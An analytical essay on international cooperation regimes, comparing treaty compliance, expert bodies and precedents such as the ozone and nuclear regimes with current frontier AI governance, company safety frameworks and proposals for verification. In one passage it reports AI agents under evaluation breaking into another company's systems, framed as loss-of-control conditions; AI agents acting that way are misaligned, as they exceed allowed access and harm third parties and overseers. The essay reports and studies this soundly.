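A treaty that every state obeys may have required very little. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) compares governments to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it now plays easier pieces. The paper measures a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

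Their model shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can gain for a while by breaking an agreement to lower them. If the agreement cuts tariffs by only 5%, the threat of suspending cooperation for two periods is enough to deter cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the threatened suspension has to be longer. With their numbers, even a threat to end cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

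Pollution from oil tankers is a good real-world test because the ships and the sea stayed the same while the rules changed. From 1954 to 1978, discharges were between three and thirty times the legal limit. A new agreement then required separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could also see a tank far more easily than a discharge at sea, so enforcement and better detection both contributed.

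This argument should lower the durability scores of the biological convention and the climate regime, because both require little of most members. The chemical convention required much more, since countries had to destroy large stocks of weapons they already had.

Downs and colleagues also call the Montreal Protocol shallow, citing research that found it mostly required cuts producers were already willing to make. This seems fair for some countries in 1987, but it is hard to believe about the later phase-out, given what experts had thought possible in 1979.

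Their example of an expert-led failure is the Mediterranean Action Plan, which many scholars had credited to an epistemic community. They say its members reached consensus by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, and that pollution then increased. Haas, who wrote a book on the plan, disagrees. He told GESDA that the pollution load had stayed basically constant despite massive growth in population and industry along the coast. If he is right about the load, the plan may have limited pollution more than it appeared to, because its effect should be measured against the pollution that growth would otherwise have caused.

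Breitmeier and colleagues found evidence against a simple version of the shallowness argument. In their larger data set, deeper or denser rules correlated with better compliance (0.40), and regimes that relied on enforcement did about as well as those that relied on advice and assistance. Downs could answer that governments write demanding rules only where they expect to keep them, which is the same selection problem.

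### The case for crediting experts

The rival explanations take each government's interests as given, which leaves those who credit experts a good reply. Haas argues that governments often work out their interests from what experts tell them. Nobody could have calculated what the United States would gain from protecting the ozone layer before chemists explained what CFCs do. On this view, experts helped establish the costs and benefits that Barrett relies on. Benedick recalls that a treaty seemed unlikely when the talks began.

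The data give this reply some support. In the smaller data set, conflicting interests did surprisingly little harm by themselves, but a great deal when the parties also understood the problem poorly. Regimes that improved knowledge changed behaviour more (0.59), although the link with compliance in the larger set was weaker (0.28). I would not rely too heavily on the higher figure, because a specialist who knows that a regime succeeded may rate its science generously too.

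Regimes do far better when their institutions are good and their problems are easy. In the same smaller data set, the odds of a significant improvement in behaviour are 19 to 1 (95%) when a capable regime faces a well-understood problem without much conflict, and 1 to 8 (11%) when a weak regime faces a poorly understood problem with serious conflict. The models behind these results do not include who drafted first, so they can't directly show whether the order affects outcomes.

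Climate change is a difficult case for those who argue that experts shape outcomes. Scientists have studied carbon dioxide and the climate since the nineteenth century, while research on stratospheric ozone chemistry took off only in the early 1970s, as Grundmann points out, yet governments acted much faster on ozone. Haas accepts that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve. His argument therefore explains how governments form their goals better than it explains whether they can achieve them.

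### Standing expert bodies

Whether experts or states start a regime may matter less than whether competent people are still involved when the first rules turn out to be wrong. Parson (1998), in *The Montreal Protocol*, calls the ozone treaty an adaptive regime, one whose members accept from the start that they cannot yet know everything their goal will require.

The same twelve cases split much more sharply when sorted by whether a standing expert body has had a regular way to get its advice into the rules. Seven have had one: ozone, safeguards, radiation, TCP/IP, recombinant DNA, chemical weapons and acid rain. All of these except safeguards did well on both measures, and none of the other five cases did.

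This result is too good to take at face value, because anyone sorting the cases already knows how they ended. The 1946 plan never had the chance to acquire a standing body, and successful regimes attract the money and members that keep one going. Under a looser definition that also counts the IPCC and the test-ban monitoring staff as standing bodies, six of the nine cases with a standing body succeeded, compared with none of the three without one. That is still a closer match to the outcomes than the opening order provides, but with so few cases it is only a hypothesis.

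"Power to revise the rules" means different things in different cases. The IETF and the radiation commission can rewrite their own texts but can't make anyone follow them, while in the treaties governments decide. In the better cases, expert advice regularly reaches people who can act on it, such as the ozone parties, who can vote if they choose, or the single NIH director in the recombinant DNA case. Majority voting does slightly better than consensus in most of Breitmeier and colleagues' comparisons.

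Several cases count against the hypothesis:

- **Climate.** The IPCC is the best-known standing expert body in the world, and emissions have kept rising.
- **Nuclear safeguards.** The IAEA had a standing advisory group from the 1970s and still did not go looking for hidden plants until after the Gulf War.
- **The Internet.** The IETF had a replacement for IPv4 by the mid-1990s, and about half of users still cannot use it.
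- **OSI.** Standing committees went on refining standards that most customers did not want.
- **The partial test ban of 1963.** It has no expert body at all and has been in force for more than sixty years.

Haas raises a different worry in the GESDA article, that experts appointed by governments tend to give the advice policymakers want. The ozone technology panel is a strong counterexample, since it often reported that members could cut faster than anyone had believed. Issues in Science and Technology describes how the panel's organisers put people with overlapping expertise but competing commercial interests in the same working group, so that someone could recognise an exaggerated claim and had a reason to challenge it. They also kept CFC producers out until 1990. This arrangement failed when companies thought they could block further controls, because they then had little reason to take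 part seriously. The resulting reports were technically weaker and easier to attack.

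## Frontier AI safety commitments so far

The developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) wrote the first rules themselves, unlike CFC producers, whom the organisers of the ozone technology panel at first kept out. The idea of having developers adopt written policies for keeping the risks of their models acceptable came from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR proposed this in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy that September, six weeks before governments held their first summit on AI safety.

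| Date | Step | Who drafted it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First company safety policy | Anthropic, after METR's idea | Voluntary |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments | Political statement |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Two host governments and the companies | Voluntary |
| January 2025 | First full International AI Safety Report | Independent experts | Advice |
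| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Independent experts | One way to comply with a binding law |
| July 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report | Independent experts | Advice |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue on AI | Two governments | Political agreement |

### Bletchley and the Safety Report

The Bletchley summit took place in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to work together to understand the risks, but did not limit what anyone could build.

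Governments also wanted a shared account of the science, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, agreed to lead the work. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. The UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 nations each nominated a member of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Governments asked for the report, but the more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over its content and did not need government approval.

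The Safety Report summarises evidence and does not draft rules. It also came too late to shape the first important commitments, because its interim version appeared four days before companies signed the Seoul pledges.

### What the Seoul signatories promised

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the two governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies. The governments published the text, but its central idea was already in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

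AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces all eight commitments. The first four contain most of the substance:

1. A company assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It explains how it chose them and gives examples.
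3. It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds.
4. It lays down what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", it will neither develop nor deploy a model whose risks it cannot bring back below the threshold.

The other four cover continued investment in safety, internal accountability, public transparency and the role of outsiders. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework setting all this out before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

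Each company chooses the threshold that triggers its promise to stop. The text calls for input from the company's home government only "as appropriate". In nuclear safeguards, by contrast, operators cannot pick their own figure, because a significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg for every country.

Governments intended to fill this gap. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced at the end of the Seoul summit that 27 nations would develop shared risk thresholds, but they have not agreed on any since. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, sees a rough consensus forming that models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations deserve extra scrutiny. Regulators can use this compute threshold to choose which models to test, but not to decide which test results are intolerable.

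The first 16 signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Four more companies had joined by February 2025. Two of the leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not signed.

### What the reviews of compliance found

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with a published framework. Six signatories had none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having broken the promise, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures. Mistral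 and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in summer 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

A published framework may still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

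| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for copying the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that matched the best-scoring company on each item would score 54% overall, three times the median. At least one competitor already promises each of those things, so a company can hardly call them impossible. The gap is largest in governance, although governance needs no new science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" about drastic steps like pausing development.

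Low scores are not surprising for a new industry, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues graded what the documents promise, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on a wider range of practices, using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The grades partly reflect a political position, because the institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence and one of its indicators is whether a company's staff endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Still, its reviewers criticized much the same faults as Stelling and colleagues did, especially vague thresholds and a lack of independent audits.

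Whether companies follow their own safety frameworks is the hardest thing to find out. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says compliance is often unclear and argues for outside reviews. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already agreed to commission such reviews. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic has put most of its framework into practice, but it relies on Anthropic's own answer to a survey.

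### Retreat from the promise to stop

Anthropic's policy originally implied that the company would pause if it could not keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe its two main reasons. A company that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. The old rules also gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

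The change was smaller than it looked, because the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to publish an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, but concluded that being honest was better than leaving in place a promise nobody would carry out. They worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reporting.

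By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support one. These positions were all conditional on competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

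This is difficult to reconcile with the Seoul text. Signatories may change how they meet the commitments if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for what competitors do. The commitments have no secretariat or complaints procedure for deciding whether a company has broken that promise, and no penalty if it has.

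Barrett's argument about treaties predicts this retreat quite well. Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol lost trade with its members, whereas a company that stops under the Seoul commitments loses business to those that carry on.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to make Anthropic disable two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide on national security grounds. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that officials imposed and lifted the 18-day suspension at their own discretion, with no established procedure. The government showed that a state can stop a model, but it had published no threshold for doing so beforehand.

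Some legislators have tried to make the companies' promises enforceable. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. A company can reduce its risk of being fined by writing a vaguer framework, because the law penalises companies for departing from what they wrote. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so it can revise its voluntary policy without changing that document.

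### The EU's code of practice

The EU worked in the opposite order. Its AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The law left the details to a code of practice.

The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting of the code. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups could comment. The experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final code in July 2025. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the obligation came before the details, but here independent experts rather than government delegates wrote the details.

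The code is more specific than the Seoul text. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. They must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved it, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the code has a legal force that the Seoul commitments lack. A company that signs and follows it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, at least until European technical standards replace it, which will not happen before August 2027. Companies that refuse to sign must prove compliance some other way. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

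Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have taken no public position. Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul, but the code requires it to give one to the AI Office, so officials may have a document that the public has not seen.

### The UN panel and its independence

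The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created both a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. States adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025. It excludes military AI. The panel works as follows:

- The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, with no more than two from any one country or employer.
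- The Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest.
- They publish one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs when they see a need.
- They present the annual report at the Dialogue.

In February 2026, the Assembly approved the proposed members by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). China, Russia and the European countries voted in favour. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, and Paraguay voted against.

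Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in running the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, yet four of its forty members work mainly for large American ones. Governments also distrusted the UN's agencies, which compete for money and mandates, and limited them to a supporting role.

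Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they left the rules of procedure out of the resolution, and the officers of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have to write them. The climate panel's member governments set its rules and approve its summaries line by line, whereas the AI panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

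The panel's reports do not need line-by-line approval, but that alone does not establish its independence. Tucker and colleagues note that Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, fund the panel, but that it had not published the amounts, the conditions or its members' declarations of interest. They stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. They also criticise the panel for relying heavily on developers' data while warning that developers assess their own models. This reliance may be hard to avoid, since companies control access to their most advanced systems.

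### From the first report to the 2027 review

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. According to the report's web page, its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Policymakers need evidence, but if they wait until it is conclusive, they may be too late to prevent the harm. Delegates faced a similar problem in 1987, when they limited CFCs six months before the Ozone Trends Panel confirmed that damage to the ozone layer had begun.

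In September the panel published a brief on one incident from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that future systems would remain controllable.

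The panel needed only weeks for this, while a cycle of climate reports takes six or seven years. But Oweke notes that these faster briefs go through less scientific review than the annual reports.

Governments held the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In September its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, reported that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes little optimism about a treaty among people in Geneva the week of the Dialogue. Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, thought binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Others put more hope in technical standards, where Chinese institutions are particularly active.

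The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The panel plans to present its next annual report there. The new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a high-level UN review in September 2027.

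Experts will therefore report before governments settle their priorities, but they are not allowed to recommend what those priorities should be. Governments cannot edit the panel's findings. However, the resolution lets them decide at the same review whether the panel continues on its present terms, so they can end its mandate if they dislike the findings.

### Delhi and the government institutes

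India hosted the fourth summit in the Bletchley series in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that dealt mainly with access to AI, skills and economic development. It put no new limits on frontier models. Companies made voluntary pledges to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. These pledges are useful, but they did not fix the problems with the Seoul commitments.

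Safety got more attention at side events. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises one at which the head of the OECD called for coordinated incident reporting and Malaysia's digital minister warned that standards have no effect unless an agency can enforce them.

Several governments have set up public institutes to test advanced models, beginning with Britain and the United States in 2023. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to link such bodies in a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have tested the same models together to learn why their results differ. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The seismologists who prepared the nuclear test-ban monitoring network did similar work,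 running joint trials without any mandate to say what governments should ban. But those seismologists came from both Cold War blocs, whereas the AI network does not include China.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun direct talks on AI. According to GCSP, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other dangerous groups. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

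Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account stressed keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

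These talks are almost purely state-first. They are also the only talks described here in which both leading AI powers discuss military uses, which the UN panel is not allowed to examine. Neither government has yet explained how it would check what the other does, a weakness similar to that of the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies they assess. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays (OpenAI,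 *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

Evaluators embedded in a company could check whether it follows its published framework, which reviewers who only read the framework could not do. They may also learn which kinds of access are useful and which secrets really need protection, as trial inspectors did at chemical plants before 1993.

Anthropic and OpenAI selected their evaluators, whereas a country under IAEA inspection can refuse an individual inspector but cannot pick a different inspectorate. An evaluator who wants to keep their access to a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR's position is especially delicate because it proposed the idea of safety frameworks, keeps a public list of who has published one, and now examines two of the companies from within.

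### A company-first regime

For the other technologies, the test is who had drafted options by the time negotiations opened. Governments have not yet opened negotiations on a binding global text about frontier AI, so the test can give only a provisional answer here. The Council of Europe's convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

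The existing arrangements are mainly company-first. In 2023, company policies contained the basic scheme of testing a model, comparing the result with a threshold, and adding safeguards or stopping. Governments took it up at Seoul in 2024. Williams and Freund write that the company frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

METR had the idea, so this could be called expert-first, but the companies set their own thresholds, and four of them have since weakened the hardest promise. The EU is the clearest exception, as its legislators decided on the obligations and independent experts wrote the details. At the UN, governments created the expert body but did not allow it to propose rules.

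AI companies have so far been able to choose both the safeguards and the level of risk at which they must stop. Chemical companies helped design the inspections of their own factories, but governments had already decided to ban chemical weapons.

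## Ways to order expert and state work on frontier AI

Many people want firmer limits on frontier AI than the stopping points companies choose for themselves. Most of their proposals follow one of four arrangements, which differ in the order in which experts and states do their work.

| Arrangement | Order of work | Closest precedent | How it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent panel | Scientists agree on the risks, then states negotiate | Climate workshops of 1985–88 | Governments praise the findings and ignore them |
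| Joint assessment | Scientists and governments produce the assessment together, then states negotiate | The IPCC | Findings arrive late and softened |
| Narrow deal | A few leading states settle one aim, then a technical group designs the checks | Non-Proliferation Treaty and Safeguards Committee | The aim never acquires checks, as with biological weapons |
| Hardened company rules | Companies and experts write rules, then governments make them binding | NIH guidelines of 1976 | The law preserves whatever companies found convenient |

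### An independent panel first

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University puts the case for starting with scientists most strongly. In Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, she calls global technical consensus a "necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment on AI harms. Finlay (2026), who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, compares today's policymakers to people regulating road safety without speed limits, crash tests or an agreed definition of a car in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. Finlay wants the UN's scientific panel to build the evidence and the UN's Global Dialogue to turn that evidence into direction for governments.

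The plan has four steps:

1. Scientists gather the evidence.
2. They work out what they agree on and how confident they are.
3. They publish without asking governments to approve the text.
4. Governments negotiate on that basis.

The International AI Safety Report records what scientists already agree on. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, thinks a second step is missing, which is the repeated, organised argument needed to widen that agreement. Before the UN created its panel, he proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, organise this work. NeurIPS relies heavily on AI companies for money, and he suggests handling this much as it handles conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer's stake in one paper is far smaller than an industry's stake in its own regulation.

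Scientific consensus is useful, but it is not a prerequisite for state action. Governments agreed to halve CFC use before scientists had confirmed that damage to the ozone layer had begun. Perlo (2025) writes in *After Paris* that governments were already working towards binding targets at the first UN climate conference in 1995, years before the strong consensus that he dates to 2001. He wants states to start negotiating on AI now, so that treaty text is ready when the risks become concrete. But his climate example also counts against this proposal. Even with early science and early diplomacy, governments needed 21 conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, which he calls meagre.

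### Governments inside the assessment

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) recommended that the UN follow the IPCC's model. Member states would settle the scope, scientists would draft the report, and officials would help produce the final summary. The work would be valuable partly because those officials also take part in other negotiations and in policymaking at home.

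Under this arrangement the assessment would have to cover far more than catastrophic risk, because many governments worry more about missing AI's benefits. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel for the first Safety Report dissented because the report's tone seemed "excessively negative". A broader report would attract more governments but also give them more to disagree about.

Some Chinese institutions also favour a UN-centred system. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes one, with attention to representation and the gap between rich and poor countries. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, and staff from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent contributed.

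An IPCC report takes five to seven years. IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, uses a somewhat lighter method, in which governments approve summaries in less detail and working groups form and dissolve as needed. Even so, Pouget and colleagues thought no single process could be both fast and politically accepted, so they proposed a second, annual report on advanced AI alone, written by independent scientists. The OECD, the International Science Council or the network of government AI institutes could host it.

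They also warned that a purely scientist-led process under the UN might dilute the material on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving states. A year later, the UN created a panel close to this description.

### Does independence make the science irrelevant?

Those who favour independent expert work say that scientists can keep talking when their governments cannot. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) cites a meeting in Beijing at which Western and Chinese researchers discussed "red lines" for AI. It concedes that governments can co-opt or blame supposedly independent experts, and that some scientists have political biases.

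Pouget and colleagues reply that governments need more than rigour to accept a finding as a basis for action. They concede that political drafting can weaken a text, especially on the likelihood of future events. This is a serious drawback for AI, because many of the most important questions are about systems that nobody has built yet.

Both sides tend to treat independence as a single quality, but governments can influence an assessment at several points:

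| Body | Who sets the subject | Who chooses the experts | Who controls the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments | A bureau of scientists, largely from governments' nominees | Authors, but governments approve the summary |
| Ozone panels | Governments | Governments | The panels |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments, in outline | Governments nominate the advisers | The experts |
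| UN AI panel | The General Assembly | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The panel |

Government editing of expert reports seems neither necessary nor sufficient for the reports to have influence. The ozone panels have the best record of getting advice into rules, though governments do not edit their reports line by line. Governments edit the IPCC's summaries, but their climate obligations became looser as the science improved, and the United States left the Paris Agreement after approving the summaries for decades.

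The ozone panels reported to regular reviews at which governments decided whether to change the controls. The UN AI panel reports to a Dialogue that cannot bind anyone. If governments ignore the panel's findings, the Dialogue's lack of binding power will probably be a more important reason than governments' lack of control over the wording. American opposition is a separate problem that no drafting procedure would have removed.

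### A narrow deal between leading states

Under the third arrangement, a few powers choose one aim that each wants for its own reasons. They appoint technical people from every side to design checks and test them at cooperative sites. Once the checks work, the governments adopt them and invite others to join.

GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* supports the Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk proposed by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. The compact would define extreme risks, set minimum safeguards and arrange a collective response. The article suggests that a shared sense of threat may be enough to bring rivals together.

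Washington and Beijing plan to exchange good practice in evaluating and testing advanced models, as well as warnings of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. An exchange about testing could become the technical group that this arrangement needs, but only if they tell it what they want to verify. Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists is a promising candidate, because both countries would benefit even if they distrusted each other.

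Some advocates of state action have a much larger aim. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act before another warning shot. In *Statement* (Aguirre 2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute calls for requiring a licence before a company develops or releases a system, and for a halt to AI that improves itself. Governments could announce a ban quickly, as they did for biological weapons. They would then have to decide which training runs were likely to produce superintelligence, and inspectors would have no equivalent of a nerve agent to look for.

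At the UN in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, but later that week he agreed to the dialogue with China. A bilateral deal is therefore easier to imagine now than a global institution.

### An IAEA for AI

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission nevertheless ask UN members to explore a global institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The United States, China, Britain and France are not among the 20 countries.

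Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives a detailed plan for an International AI Agency. Government institutes would first test frontier models and compare results through their network. Summits would turn the lessons into safeguards. The agency would then monitor whether countries applied them, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. A second agreement would let countries import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.

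Chips are attractive to inspectors because they are physical and few firms can make them. Many steps in producing them depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods Belfield uses for comparison has 6 to 59 manufacturers. One proposed check sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips without revealing to the auditor what they are computing. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run.

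Suppose a company secretly uses 1% of its registered chips for such a run, and that any chip in use for the run always fails the test. The chance that 300 random challenges all miss these chips is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This detection rate is far better than annual accounting can achieve at a large plutonium plant, but the check can't detect a run in a data centre with unregistered chips. Iraq exploited the same kind of gap before 1991.

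Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and also summarises their critics:

- Nuclear weapons have one purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy.
- Software is harder to detect than a reactor.
- Private companies do much of the research.
- Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.
- The technology is changing quickly and unpredictably.

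In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. Belfield's reply would be to control the chips, but he concedes that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make his proposals much less compelling.

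Hatz thinks the comparison with nuclear policy is useful even where the technologies differ, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative. One work in the review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to preserve American dominance, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. This contrast poses a problem for another part of Belfield's plan, a frontier AI project led by the United States and its allies that leaves agreements with adversaries until last.

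People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually mean an agency with the IAEA's present powers, which are much broader than those it had in 1957. An AI agency founded before states made any broad commitment would probably start with narrow powers too.

### A conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict AI development only under certain conditions. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing would need audits of the model and of the company's security and management. A network of government institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. An earlier TIME article on the idea explains its appeal by noting that many people think an immediate global pause is politically unacceptable, because it could be in force long before anyone would otherwise have built the system it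 was meant to prevent.

Supporters of a threshold disagree widely about where to set it. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare would start close oversight at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ computing operations, a ten-thousandfold range. By Belfield's figures, the lowest threshold would cover GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019 that used about 2 × 10²¹ operations, and the highest would only just cover GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10²⁵.

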